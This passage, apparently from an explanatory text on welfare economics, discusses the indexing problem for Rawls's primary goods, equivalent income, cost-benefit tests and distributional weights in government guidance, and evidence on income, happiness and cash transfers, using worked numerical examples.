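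Anyone persuaded by Rawls's original position has a further reason to side with Sen. People in that position, who don't know their own abilities, would want society to give more to those born with less ability, so that nobody would be short of both abilities and resources. Pogge calls this argument powerful and doesn't deny that people would choose this way, but he rejects the original position itself.

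The dispute matters less for running a programme than for finding a theory of justice, because a programme can give people money and check the results by looking at what they are able to do. Pogge accepts this use of capabilities. He says that if people with incomes above the poverty line are malnourished, there is a problem with the line or with the way money reaches them.

Suppose a town gives 400 poor households £40 a week per adult for food, and a survey finds that 60 adults are still malnourished. If most of them are women, the money may be going to the head of the household, and the town could pay each adult separately. If nearly all of them live in one district, the only shop there may be charging too much, and a delivery service might help more than a larger payment. If illness has raised their need for food, they need more than the standard amount, whatever caused the illness. If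 the survey finds no pattern, £40 is probably too little.

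## Combining several goods into one number

A town that only wants its residents to be fed can count how many are malnourished. If it also cares about their free time and their say at work, some people will do well on one measure and badly on another, and the town will need a way to decide who is worst off. An *index* is a single number that combines amounts of several goods, and choosing one is called the *indexing problem*. It arises for Rawls's list of primary goods and for any list of capabilities with more than one item.

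The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2013), in *The Indexing Problem Part One*, explains the problem through people choosing principles behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. If one principle would give them at least as much of every good as another, and more of at least one, it is plainly better. But if it would give them more opportunity and less wealth, or more income and less power, they need to know how much of one good makes up for the loss of another.

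Suppose one job pays £1,000 a week and leaves two free hours a day, while another pays £400 and leaves nine. If we value each daily free hour at £50 a week, the first job totals £1,100 and the second £850. At £100, the totals are £1,200 and £1,300. The second job ranks higher once we value each daily free hour at more than about £86 a week.

People with different ends will want different weights. Ada needs time to practise sailing, and she would give up to £700 a week for six more free hours a day, or about £117 a week for each extra daily hour. Ben is saving for his school and would give up to £500 a week for eight more, or £62.50 for each. Ada would therefore take the second job and Ben the first. If they can choose for themselves, nobody has to decide whose weight is right. The difficulty begins when somebody has to judge which of them is better off, for example to decide who should get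 a grant.

### More of both, and no better off

The seemingly safe principle that a person with more of every good is better off conflicts with letting people judge their own lives. Suppose Ada finds £1,000 a week with 2 free hours a day as good as £300 with 8, and Ben finds £900 with 1 free hour as good as £400 with 9. In the first position listed for each, Ada has more income and leisure than Ben, so the principle implies that she is better off. In the second, Ben has more of both, so it implies that he is better off. But each finds their own two positions equally good, so moving from the first to the second should not change which of them is better off.

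When each has the first of these positions, Ada has more of both goods than Ben. When each has the second, Ben has more of both than Ada. Yet neither of them thinks that their own life has become better or worse. An index that follows each person's preferences must give Ada the same number in both her positions, and Ben the same number in both of his. If it also puts whoever has more of both goods ahead, then

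Ada at (10, 2) > Ben at (9, 1) = Ben at (4, 9) > Ada at (3, 8) = Ada at (10, 2).

This would make Ada's number larger than itself, so no such index exists.

The proof doesn't depend on anyone being exactly indifferent. If we add £10 a week and six minutes a day to Ada's second position and to Ben's first, Ada will prefer her second position and Ben his first, and the chain will still be circular. In *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (2006), the economist Marc Fleurbaey explains why having more can be a misleading sign of being better off. A person may have more of everything than her neighbour but be far from the mix she wants, while he is close to the mix he wants.

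Fleurbaey also proves a general version, which assumes that people want more of every good, that small changes in what they have make only small differences to them, and that they don't prefer extremes to mixtures. Under these assumptions, an index can both respect everyone's preferences and rank whoever has more of every good higher only if everyone ranks all the bundles being compared in the same order.

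Theorists had found problems of this kind in Rawls's theory since the 1970s. Plott (1978), in *Rawls's Theory of Justice*, announced an impossibility result, and Gibbard (1979), in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, held that Rawls does not adequately explain how to construct his index. Gibbard proposed a version of Rawls's principle that uses no index and ranks people's prospects for opportunities but leaves some pairs unranked.

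The conflict remains even if the ranking is incomplete. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, consider rankings of whole distributions of goods that may leave many pairs unranked. They require that one distribution rank above another if everyone prefers it. They also require that a transfer from someone who has more goods to someone who has less never make things worse, as long as it leaves the first person ahead. No consistent ranking meets both requirements if even two people in the group have different preferences. The conflict also arises among distributions that differ only slightly, so a government can't avoid it by making only small reforms. They found an exception when there are only two people and a fixed stock of goods to divide, but it disappears with a third person.

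They prove a similar result about bundles that change hands. Suppose Ada has the job at (10, 2) and Ben has the one at (4, 9). Their employer lets them swap, but each loses £50 a week and half an hour a day in the change. Ada ends up at (3.5, 8.5) and Ben at (9.5, 1.5). Ada is pleased, because she would have given up £700 a week for six more hours a day and has given up only £650 for six and a half. Ben is also pleased, because he gains £550 a week for seven and a half hours a day that were worth about £470 to him. But each job now offers less of both goods, so any index based only on the goods will show a loss. An employer who sees such a fall after letting staff rearrange their work should ask them about it before reversing the policy.

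### Arrow's objection and Rawls's answer

Rawls used primary goods partly to avoid comparing how satisfied different people are. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1973) replied that if there is more than one primary good, combining them is in principle as difficult as the comparison Rawls wanted to avoid. His example was a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year and so, like Farah, has costs that other people don't. If Rawls added health to his list of primary goods to allow for this, he would need a rate of exchange between health and wealth, and people disagree about that just as they disagree about what makes life satisfying.

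Arrow added that if Rawls could reduce everything to a single good, utilitarians could use the same good to add up people's welfare, and Rawls would lose an advantage over them. He acknowledged that Rawls needs somewhat less than utilitarians do, because finding the worst-off person only requires ranking people, while adding up their welfare also requires comparable units.

Rawls tried to limit how much the goods had to be weighed against each other. In his theory, basic liberties come first and are equal for everyone, so nobody has to weigh them against income. He thought the other goods need weights only for the least advantaged group, and he proposed setting those weights by asking which combination it would be rational for a representative member of that group to prefer. He admitted that this relies on intuitive estimates.

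Rashid (2017), in *John Rawls' Primary Goods Approach to Justice*, objects that we can't identify the least advantaged group without an index. Rawls's partial answer was that people in better positions often have more of every good that is unequally shared, but this doesn't hold for Ada and Ben. Giving income absolute priority over leisure, as Rawls did with liberty, would also be unattractive, because a woman with no free time would then count as better off than one with every evening free and £1 a week less.

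Fleurbaey reports that the philosopher Richard Arneson posed this as a dilemma in 1990. If everyone's goods get the same weights, people with unusual preferences can complain that officials are judging their lives by someone else's idea of a good life. For example, if the town uses Ben's £62.50 for everybody, Ada's move from (10, 2) to (3, 8) will look like a fall from £1,125 to £800, even though she doesn't mind the change. If the weights follow each person's preferences instead, Rawls seems to be measuring welfare after all.

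Rawls gave his fullest reply in his 1982 essay on primary goods. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had suggested comparing people by deeper preferences that everyone shares, about personal characteristics as well as goods. Rawls rejected this because he thought citizens' views of a good life are both opposed and incommensurable. He granted that an index might look like "ad hoc patchwork" to an economist, but he saw choosing one as "a moral and practical problem" about fair terms for sharing resources, not as an attempt to measure a psychological quantity.

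This answers Arrow if the index is only a public rule about what citizens owe one another, but we can then no longer claim that a person with a higher number is better off by her own standards. A council can defend using such a rule to hand out grants, but it shouldn't then tell Ada that she is £325 worse off. Rawls later made the stronger assumption that all citizens need roughly the same kinds of primary goods for their plans. He said that without some such assumption, the index problem "is known to be insoluble".

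### Prices and incomes

The most familiar weights are market prices. If an hour of free time a day costs £100 a week in lost wages, Ada's two positions are worth £1,200 and £1,100, and Ben's are worth £1,000 and £1,300. So Ada appears to lose £100 and Ben appears to gain £300 from changes that neither of them cares about.

If people could freely sell and buy back their hours, Ada would work less and Ben would work more until another free hour was worth about £100 to each of them. The price would then be a good guide to small changes. But many jobs have fixed hours, and some goods have no proper market. Fleurbaey and Trannoy mention health and education, and doubt that prices deserve much authority in an imperfect economy. They point out that a black market in kidneys shows what some poor people would accept for one, but that few of us would want to judge welfare by that figure. Actual prices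 also depend on who has money to spend, unlike prices in Dworkin's auction, where everyone starts with equal shares.

Counting only income avoids the need for weights. Rashid cites Rawls's claim that the people with the least income and wealth will also have less of the other primary goods. Where this is true, income is enough to identify the worst-off people. A town can test the claim by checking how many of the tenth of residents with the lowest incomes are also badly off in other ways, such as having insecure housing or no say over their work. It should also look for people with good incomes who are badly off in these other ways, since an income limit will miss them.

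Income is probably a fairly good guide to goods that money buys or that tend to come with well-paid jobs, but a poor guide to anything people give up money to get. Measured by income, someone who goes from £1,000 a week to £300 to have her days free will look much worse off than her former colleagues.

### Ranking only the clear cases

Sen suggested ranking people only where every reasonable set of weights gives the same answer. Suppose a firm is choosing one of the two jobs described earlier as the standard contract for all its staff, and every employee values a daily free hour at somewhere between £100 and £150 a week. They will all prefer £400 and nine hours to £1,000 and two, because anyone who values the hour at more than £86 does. The firm can offer the £400 contract without agreeing on a weight. If their values run from £60 to £120, the staff will disagree, and the firm would do better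 to offer both contracts.

This works because the firm is choosing the same package for everyone. Comparing people who have different packages is harder, because even the judgment that someone with more of both goods is better off, which all weightings support, led to the contradiction about Ada and Ben. Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, therefore conclude that Sen's approach doesn't solve the indexing problem. We can keep the approach as a public rule, as Rawls kept his index, only if we accept that it will sometimes overrule the people concerned. Fleurbaey and Trannoy think comparing amounts is still reasonable where we know little about people's preferences, or where it would be wrong to use what we know.

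An organisation can also publish the separate figures and let people debate how to weigh them. In *Social Progress... A Compass*, Richardson, Schokkaert and colleagues think disagreement about weights is inevitable, and recommend a set of "report cards" to inform public discussion. A council with one grant to give still has to choose a recipient, but it can say which weights would have changed its choice.

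### Equivalent income

Another method uses each person's own preferences without measuring satisfaction. It sets a reference amount for every good except income. A person's *equivalent income* is the income that, together with those reference amounts, would be as good for her as what she has now.

This example uses five free hours a day as the reference and assumes, for simplicity, that each extra hour is always worth the same to a given person. Ada at (10, 2) needs three more hours to reach the reference and would give up £350 for them, so her equivalent income is £650. Ben at (9, 1) needs four more and would give up £250, so his is also £650. These figures stay the same when Ada moves to (3, 8) and Ben to (4, 9), as they should, because neither thinks the move has left them better or worse off. Choosing a different number of free hours as the reference would change the equivalent incomes.

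| Reference leisure | Ada's equivalent income | Ben's equivalent income |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours a day | £1,000 | £837.50 |
| 5 hours a day | £650 | £650 |
| 8 hours a day | £300 | £462.50 |

Whoever chooses the reference amount of leisure therefore decides whether Ada or Ben counts as better off. With a reference of eight hours, Ben counts as better off even at (9, 1), where Ada has more money and more leisure than he does. The rule that more of everything is better holds only among people who already have the reference amount of leisure.

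Fleurbaey describes a similar method, which scales a whole reference bundle up or down until a person finds it as good as her own. He presents such measures as a way to avoid Arneson's dilemma, since they neither impose one set of weights on everybody nor compare satisfaction. They rely on how people rank positions that nobody in the comparison holds, and Fleurbaey uses the example of equal shares to explain why those rankings should matter. If one person would rather have an equal share of the available resources than what she has, and another prefers what he has, there is some reason to think that she has been treated less well.

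A reference is easier to choose for some goods than for leisure. For health, the natural choice is being well. Suppose Arrow's haemophiliac earns $12,000 a year and has $8,000 left after paying for treatment. Because treatment takes up time and doesn't remove all the risk, he would be equally content with $7,500 and good health. His equivalent income is therefore $7,500, so he counts as worse off than a healthy person earning $8,000, even though he earns 50% more.

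The figure of $7,500 has to come from asking him or from watching what people like him choose. If a grant depends on his answer, he has a reason to understate it, so an official would do better to use a survey that doesn't affect anyone's payment. For leisure, she should repeat the calculation with several references. If the same people are worst off each time, she can use the result with some confidence. If the order reverses, as it does for Ada and Ben, she needs a reason both could accept for preferring one reference, or she should treat their claims as equal.

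## Adding money up across richer and poorer people

Equivalent income expresses each person's position in pounds. Adding those pounds together one for one requires the further assumption that a pound is equally important whoever gets it. Everyone in a town may want more money for themselves without agreeing that the town is better off whenever its total income rises, because the total can rise while some of them lose, as it did under the trustee's third plan.

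### Winners who could pay the losers

Governments usually add up money in a *cost-benefit analysis*, which puts a money value on a policy's effects and compares the gains with the losses. For things without a market price, analysts often use people's *willingness to pay*, the most money they would give up to get something.

Suppose an airport could move a night flight path from Helen's street to Ian's. Helen earns £120,000 a year and would pay £1,000 a year for the quiet. Ian earns £30,000 and would need £800 a year to make up for the noise. The gain exceeds the loss by £200 a year, so a cost-benefit analysis favours the move.

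In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks gave a reason for relying on this surplus. If Helen paid Ian £900, each would be £100 better off than before the policy. A policy passes the *Kaldor-Hicks test* if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still gain. The winners don't have to actually pay, so the policy still passes if Helen keeps her £1,000 and Ian is £800 worse off.

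Kaldor was answering Lionel Robbins, who had argued that economists can't show scientifically that one person's gain in satisfaction outweighs another's loss. Kaldor wanted a test that avoided such comparisons. If Helen really pays Ian, both of them gain, so we don't need to compare. But if she doesn't pay him, we can call the move an improvement only by comparing her gain with his loss.

The result also depends on whether the analyst asks how much Ian would want in return for accepting the noise or how much he could pay to prevent it. He might want £800 but be able to spare only £400. An analyst who uses the £400 will report a surplus of £600. The Kaldor-Hicks test requires the £800, because compensation has to leave Ian as well off as he was before the noise.

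The airport could actually pay the compensation by charging a levy on the streets that become quieter and giving the money to the streets that become noisier. Both Helen and Ian can gain, but only if running the scheme costs less than £200 for each pair of households like theirs.

### Posner's case and Dworkin's book

In the 1970s the American legal scholar Richard Posner, later a judge, proposed that courts decide cases so as to maximise society's wealth. He measured wealth by what people would pay for things, or would accept for things they already own. He thought this principle explained many of the rules that judges had developed over the centuries and was also a good guide to policy.

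*Posner's Wealth Maximization for Welfare Maximization*, by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (2016), lists Posner's reasons for preferring wealth to happiness. Posner argued that happiness is hard to measure and that it is unclear whether to count the happiness of foreigners or animals. He also thought that aiming at happiness could justify monstrous acts, such as the undetected murder of a spiteful and unhappy old grandfather. Ng answers that we also have to decide whether to count foreigners' wealth. He adds that maximising wealth could lead to worse results, since total wealth might be highest when a tiny minority is extremely rich and everyone else is starving.

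Posner also appealed to consent. Suppose the law makes drivers pay only for accidents they cause carelessly, and this costs less to run than making them pay for every accident. Someone injured by a careful driver gets nothing from that driver. But if the cheaper rule has lowered everyone's insurance premiums, Posner thought the victim had in effect accepted the risk, as someone who buys a lottery ticket accepts the risk of losing. This is fairly convincing where the same people share the risks and the savings. But as Ng points out, many people who lose from wealth maximisation never agreed to any such arrangement. Ian, for instance, got no discount for the risk that the planes would be sent his way.

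The best-known reply to Posner is Dworkin's *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). Dworkin imagined that Derek owns a book he would sell for $2 and that Amartya would pay $3 for it. Bargaining would take time and trouble, so a tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya. By Posner's measure, society is now richer, although Derek has lost his book and received nothing. Dworkin thought the extra wealth had not made society better in any respect, so there was no gain to weigh against the injustice to Derek.

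In a second version, Derek is poor and ill, and the book is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 because there is a small chance he will read it one day. The forced transfer still increases wealth, but it clearly harms Derek more than it helps Amartya. An ordinary sale at $2.50 would be much easier to defend, because Derek could buy his medicine. Amartya would get the book in either case, so the sale is better because Derek is paid.

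Posner replied to Dworkin in the same journal, but Ng reports that by the mid-1980s Posner no longer treated wealth maximisation as the only principle. Dworkin's example is a strong argument against valuing wealth for its own sake, but a weaker one against using wealth as a stand-in, because someone who does so can accept that it sometimes gives the wrong answer. They still need a reason to think it usually gives the right one.

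Ng adds that the total itself may be unclear. Suppose an island has 100 coils of rope and 100 sacks of rice. If Ada owns everything and thinks a coil is worth two sacks, the island's wealth is 150 coils. If Ben owns everything and thinks a sack is worth two coils, the same goods are worth 300 coils. Ng thinks this matters little for most decisions in a large economy, because those decisions hardly change prices.

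### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Ng agrees with Dworkin that wealth has no value in itself. He still recommends maximising it in particular decisions, counting a dollar as a dollar whoever receives it, and leaving redistribution to taxes and benefits. His example is cheap parking in a city centre, which helps poorer drivers but makes everyone waste time and petrol looking for a space. Ng would raise the price until there were enough empty spaces, and would tax the rich more to give the poor more help.

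Suppose the city has equal numbers of poorer and richer drivers, and that cheap parking leaves each poorer driver £100 a year better off than full-price parking would, and each richer driver £150 a year worse off. The city could instead charge the full price, tax each richer driver £125 a year and pay each poorer driver £125 a year. Every driver would then be £25 a year better off than with cheap parking.

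Higher taxes on the rich may discourage them from earning. Ng answers that cheap parking has the same effect, because people earn money for what it can buy, and a higher salary is worth less if it can't buy a convenient space. Each scheme in the example narrows the gap between richer and poorer drivers by £250, so they should discourage work about equally, but only cheap parking wastes time and petrol. In 1984, Ng published a general proof that a government can replace inefficient measures of this kind with taxes and make every income group better off.

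The legal scholar Daniel Hemel (2024), in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, also argues that redistributing through regulations usually weakens the incentive to earn. For example, a rule that reduces ground-level ozone may help poorer people more, because richer people are more likely to have air conditioning and keep their windows shut. People then have less to gain from becoming richer.

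Hemel shows how to estimate the cost. Suppose a rule makes the part of each extra pound that people keep worth 1 per cent less to them, and they respond by cutting their taxable income by 0.25 per cent. Someone earning £120,000 will earn £300 less, and at a tax rate of 40 per cent the government will lose £120. Economists call the resources society loses in this way *deadweight loss*.

Hemel also gives an exception. Each extra inch of height is associated with weekly earnings about 1.4 to 2.9 per cent higher on average. If airlines had to put their seats further apart, taller passengers would gain and shorter ones would pay higher fares for legroom they didn't need. A regulator could refuse such a rule because it takes from people who are poorer on average. Refusing wouldn't discourage anyone from working, since earning more doesn't make an adult taller.

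Ng's result is about income groups, and he acknowledges that individuals within a group may lose. A cleaner who drives into the city every day could pay £500 more for parking and get only £125 back.

A more serious difficulty is that the taxes may never change. Ng considers a judge who can't control taxes and wants to help a poor person in the case before her. He thinks that decades of such decisions produced many inefficient policies, and that these probably helped persuade governments to make income taxes less progressive from the 1970s. Even if this conjecture about political history is right, an airport authority has no reason to expect the government to compensate Ian after this particular decision.

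The White House Office of Management and Budget, explaining its 2023 guidance on regulation, doubted that governments could even come close to compensating losers without cost. This objection is stronger against the Kaldor-Hicks test than against Ng's argument, which allows for the cost of redistribution. But Ng's argument still requires a government that will actually redistribute, so it is better suited to a finance ministry that controls taxes than to a charity or a parish council.

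Ng also limits his rule to fairly ordinary sums. He would rather give $10,000 each to 100 million people than $1 trillion to one person chosen at random, although the totals are the same.

### Counting a pound for more when a poorer person gets it

Instead of relying on taxes, an analyst can multiply each person's gain or loss by a *distributional weight*, which is higher for people with lower incomes. A common formula is

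weight = (typical income ÷ person's income)^*e*.

The exponent *e* describes how quickly the weight given to an extra pound falls as income rises. If *e* is 0, a pound counts the same for everyone. If *e* is 1, doubling someone's income halves the weight, so an extra 1 per cent of income counts equally for rich and poor. If *e* is above 1, the weight falls proportionally faster than income rises.

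Suppose the typical income is £60,000 and the exponent is 1.4. Helen's weight is then (60,000 ÷ 120,000)^1.4, or about 0.38, and Ian's is (60,000 ÷ 30,000)^1.4, or about 2.64. Helen's £1,000 gain counts as £379 and Ian's £800 loss as £2,111. With these weights, moving the flight path produces a net loss of about £1,730 instead of a net gain of £200.

Any exponent above about 0.16 makes the move a loss, so the choice of exponent hardly matters here. It would matter more if Ian lost only £200.

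| Exponent | Helen gains £1,000, Ian loses £800 | Helen gains £1,000, Ian loses £200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +£200 | +£800 |
| 1.0 | −£1,100 | +£100 |
| 1.3 | −£1,564 | −£86 |
| 1.4 | −£1,732 | −£149 |

An analyst should therefore find the exponent at which the answer changes, which is about 1.16 in the second case. If the evidence doesn't clearly show whether the true exponent is above or below that value, the weighted total isn't enough to make the decision.

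One way to estimate the exponent is to ask people with different incomes how happy they are. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008), in *The marginal utility of income*, used six sets of surveys from more than 50 countries and got estimates between 1.19 and 1.34, with a combined figure of 1.26. These estimates are close to each other, but they depend on how a step on a happiness scale relates to a real difference in well-being.

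Other methods give very different answers. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* reports median estimates of the exponent from 0.6 to 13.2 for different kinds of hypothetical choice, such as taking risks, spending now or later, and helping others. At 13.2, £1 to Ian would count as much as about £9,400 to someone on the typical income. The range suggests that people's answers about risk or generosity don't all measure how much good an extra pound does.

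Weights can also favour wasteful ways of helping people. Suppose a policy costs Helen £1,000 and gives Ian £200. With an exponent of 1.4, it passes with a weighted gain of £149, yet both would prefer that she give him £500. This is the simplest form of Ng's objection. Anyone who approves a policy because of the weights should therefore first check whether a cash payment would do more. If nobody can arrange the payment, the weighted result may still be the best guide.

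### What governments do

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, gives analysts a formula for weights. They divide the national median income by the median income of the affected group, after adjusting for household size, and raise the result to the power of 1.3. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.5. Analysts who use weights must show the unweighted result beside the weighted one, so that ministers can see the difference.

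The guide describes grants and taxes as transfers that do not by themselves make society better or worse off, because the payer's loss equals the recipient's gain. When gains and losses are weighted, taking £100 from Helen and giving it to Ian counts as a large gain. The Treasury therefore also requires analysts to show which groups gain or lose.

The Treasury uses different exponents for different purposes. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes an exponent of 1.0 for comparing benefits to people now with benefits to people who will probably be richer later, though it notes estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. As the table shows, the difference between 1.0 and 1.3 is enough to reverse some decisions, so analysts should say when their result depends on which exponent they use.

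American agencies briefly had a similar option. In November 2023 OMB revised Circular A-4, its guidance on the costs and benefits of regulations, to let agencies use weights with an exponent of 1.4. A household with a third of the median income would get a weight of about 4.7. The circular didn't apply the weights to risks to life, so saving a poor person's life didn't count for more than saving a rich person's.

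OMB's circular let agencies decide when to analyse who gains and loses. One commenter on the draft warned that they would do so only when it supported the rule they wanted. Hemel objected that the circular counted the benefits of redistribution but ignored the deadweight loss. Agencies would also have had trouble finding the right incomes to put into the formula, because the cost of a car safety rule, for example, may fall on buyers, workers or shareholders.

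According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and restore the 2003 version, in an executive order titled *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*. OMB did so in February. Under the 2003 version, agencies should describe separately who gains and who loses, but they are not given a set of weights.

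Experts still disagree about what should replace it. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), Joseph Cordes supports updating the guidance, with some reservations. He was one of eight experts who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB.

### Comparing how well off people are

Using weights requires us to compare what a pound does for Helen with what it does for Ian. Robbins explained his doubts about such comparisons in 1938 with a story about a high-caste Brahmin who said he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he didn't think he could prove him wrong scientifically.

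Ng accepts that such comparisons are difficult but thinks we can make rough ones. He also points out that willingness to pay is an indirect measure of how strongly people want things. Anyone who adds up willingness to pay and calls the larger total better is therefore making these comparisons too, using a measure that gives the rich more influence.

We may have some reason to divide money equally even if we don't know who is more capable of happiness. Ng cites an argument for this that the economist Abba Lerner made in 1944. Suppose an official has to divide the £40,000 between Farah and George without knowing which of them gets twice as much satisfaction from any given income. On the same square-root scale as before, giving each of them £20,000 produces a total satisfaction of about 424. Giving £32,000 to one and £8,000 to the other produces about 447 if the official guesses correctly and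 358 if she doesn't. That averages about 402, which is less than the equal division produces.

This argument assumes that each extra pound matters less as a person gets richer. It also no longer holds once the official learns something relevant about the people, such as Farah's extra costs. But it is a partial answer to the Brahmin, because he needs evidence that he is more capable of happiness before he can claim a larger share on that basis.

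### Income and well-being

In *High Income Improves Evaluation of Life but Not Emotional Well-Being* (2010), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a survey of Americans. People rated their lives from 0 to 10 and said whether they had felt emotions such as happiness, worry and sadness the day before. Life ratings kept rising with income, but daily feelings improved only up to about $75,000 a year.

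Matthew Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced Well-Being Rises with Income, Even Above $75,000 per Year*, found no such limit. He collected about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans, who used their phones to rate how they felt at various moments on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Average well-being rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of income, and about as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

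On a logarithmic scale, going from £30,000 to £60,000 is as big a step as going from £60,000 to £120,000. So if we take the well-being scale at face value, an extra pound raises Ian's well-being about four times as much as Helen's, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. Well-being can therefore keep rising with income while each extra pound adds less. This means the lack of a plateau is not an argument against redistribution, though people sometimes treat it as one.

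Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to explain their different results, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), they reanalysed Killingsworth's data and found that the link between income and well-being depended on how happy people were compared with others on similar incomes. Among roughly the least happy fifth, well-being rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. It kept rising for everyone else, and for the happiest 30 per cent it rose faster above $100,000. They concluded that the 2010 study's questions could detect unhappiness but couldn't distinguish well between fairly happy and very happy people.

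The averages also don't show how weakly income and happiness are related. The correlation in Killingsworth's data was only 0.09, so income accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in happiness. Typical happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between households on $15,000 and households on $250,000, or a little over one point for each doubling of income. We can't tell much about how happy Helen or Ian is from their incomes.

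In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth compared these results with earlier surveys of people worth millions of dollars or more, who were more satisfied with their lives than people earning over $500,000 a year. But the very rich people came from separate surveys and may differ from everyone else in more than wealth.

None of these studies gave people money, so the pattern may arise partly because cheerful or healthy people earn more. *Wealth Redistribution Promotes Happiness* (Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn, 2022) reports an experiment in which two wealthy donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries. The recipients became happier than a comparison group who got nothing. The gain was about three times as large in lower-income countries as in higher-income ones, though the money still had a detectable effect on the happiness of people with household incomes up to $123,000.

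The effects of extra money don't always last. Sarah Miller, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, studied an American trial that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payments reduced stress at first, but the difference disappeared by the second year. People may still have had good reasons to want the money, since they use it for things other than happiness.

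Overall, the evidence supports giving more weight to a poorer group's money, but not any exact exponent. Like Marshall's comparison of Sheffield and Leeds, these weights are more useful for large groups than for individuals. If 5,000 households live under each flight path, and one group earns four times as much as the other, the airport can reasonably use weights as a default. If only Helen and Ian are affected, it should ask them, because Ian may work nights and hardly notice the planes, while Helen may be ill and badly need the sleep. Her higher income would then be a bad reason to leave the noise over her house.

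## Finding the ends that money serves badly

An airport that knows only Helen's and Ian's incomes can't tell which of them needs the quiet more. The usual response is to give people money and let them buy what suits them. If that is a good response, people who receive cash should spend it in different ways and generally value it more than goods that cost the same. Economists have tested both predictions.

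### Cash, presents and aid programmes

Waldfogel (1993), in *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, asked 86 Yale economics students to estimate what their presents had cost the givers and how much they would have paid for them, ignoring sentiment. On average, they estimated a cost of $438 and would have paid $313. In a second survey, 58 students named the amount of cash that would be as good as each gift, again ignoring sentiment. They valued presents costing about $509 at $462, a smaller gap, which fits the usual finding that people want more for giving a thing up than they would pay to get it. Waldfogel concluded that giving presents destroys between a tenth and a third of their value.

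The students valued gifts from friends at about 99 per cent of their cost and gifts from grandparents at about 63 per cent. The figure for friends is imprecise because it comes from only 31 gifts. Grandparents gave cash or gift certificates 42 per cent of the time, and friends did so 6 per cent of the time. People seem to turn to money when they know little about what the other person wants, much as the trustee does.

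Poor households are a more important test, because a badly chosen gift hurts them more. In *The short-term impact of unconditional cash transfers to the poor*, Haushofer and Shapiro (2016) studied payments by the charity GiveDirectly in rural Kenya. The sample was 1,440 households in 120 villages, according to J-PAL's *Improving Economic and Psychological Well-being through Unconditional Cash Transfer in Kenya*. A lottery decided which households got money, whether they got $404 or $1,525 (adjusted for local prices), and whether it came all at once or monthly. Nine months after they began, the payments had raised a household's monthly consumption from $158 to $193. Recipients also reported much better psychological well-being.

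Households paid monthly were more likely to eat better, and those paid all at once were more likely to buy durable goods. Haushofer and Shapiro take this as a sign that the families found it hard to save or borrow. The timing of a payment can therefore determine which ends it serves, as it did for Ada when her bank charged her 30 per cent.

While the Kenyan trial compared cash with nothing, *Cash versus Kind* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2023) compared cash with a nutrition programme in 248 Rwandan villages. The programme offered poor families with young children or a pregnant mother lessons in nutrition and hygiene, seeds, small livestock and savings clubs. Nobody knew in advance exactly what the programme would cost, so McIntosh and Zeitlin had GiveDirectly pay several different amounts in other villages and used the results to estimate the effect of cash at exactly the same cost.

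About a year later, neither the programme nor $124 in cash had improved the children's growth or the variety of what families ate. Families in the programme consumed about 19 per cent less than families given cash of equal cost. They also saved more, while those given cash paid off debts and bought more assets. The savings clubs typically paid about 5 per cent interest and lenders charged from 22 to over 60 per cent, so a family with debts often had good reason to repay them before saving. A much larger payment, costing $517, improved diets and modestly improved growth, but there was no equally expensive programme to compare it with.

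This result favours cash, but the researchers measured the children only eight or nine months after the lessons began, which may be too soon. GiveDirectly also handed out a leaflet about child nutrition, so the payment came with some advice. Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy reports that the Rwandan government has since introduced nutrition programmes that include cash.

People can need advice as well as money to get what they want. A mother can want a healthy child and have the money for better food without knowing which foods to buy. *Food Transfers, Cash Transfers, Behavior Change Communication and Child Nutrition* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and Roy, 2024) reports two-year trials in two poor rural areas of Bangladesh that compared cash, food of equal value and mixtures of the two. Some families also got training in nutrition. Only cash combined with training made children less likely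 to be too short for their age.

The results of another Kenyan trial went against the prediction that people value cash more. Shapiro (2019), in *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness*, asked about 3,000 people how much cash would leave them as well off as farm training, seeds and fertiliser, or 25 chicks. Most named a sum larger than the programme's cost. For the training, the median answer was 10,000 shillings and the cost was 1,500.

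A lottery then gave each person either a programme or its cost in cash. Six months later the two groups had similar consumption, food and assets, and people who got whichever they had valued more were no better off. Perhaps they had overestimated the programmes, or gave the answers they thought the interviewers wanted. The people who got cash felt slightly more in control of their lives and slightly more trusted. So the case for cash in this trial rests more on how people felt they were treated than on what they bought.

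### Spending money on time

In the American trial where payments of $1,000 a month reduced stress only at first, the payments raised the average household's income by about 40 per cent (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*). According to the paper's January 2026 revision, recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and earned about $1,800 a year less. They spent more in nearly every category and used most of the time they gained for leisure.

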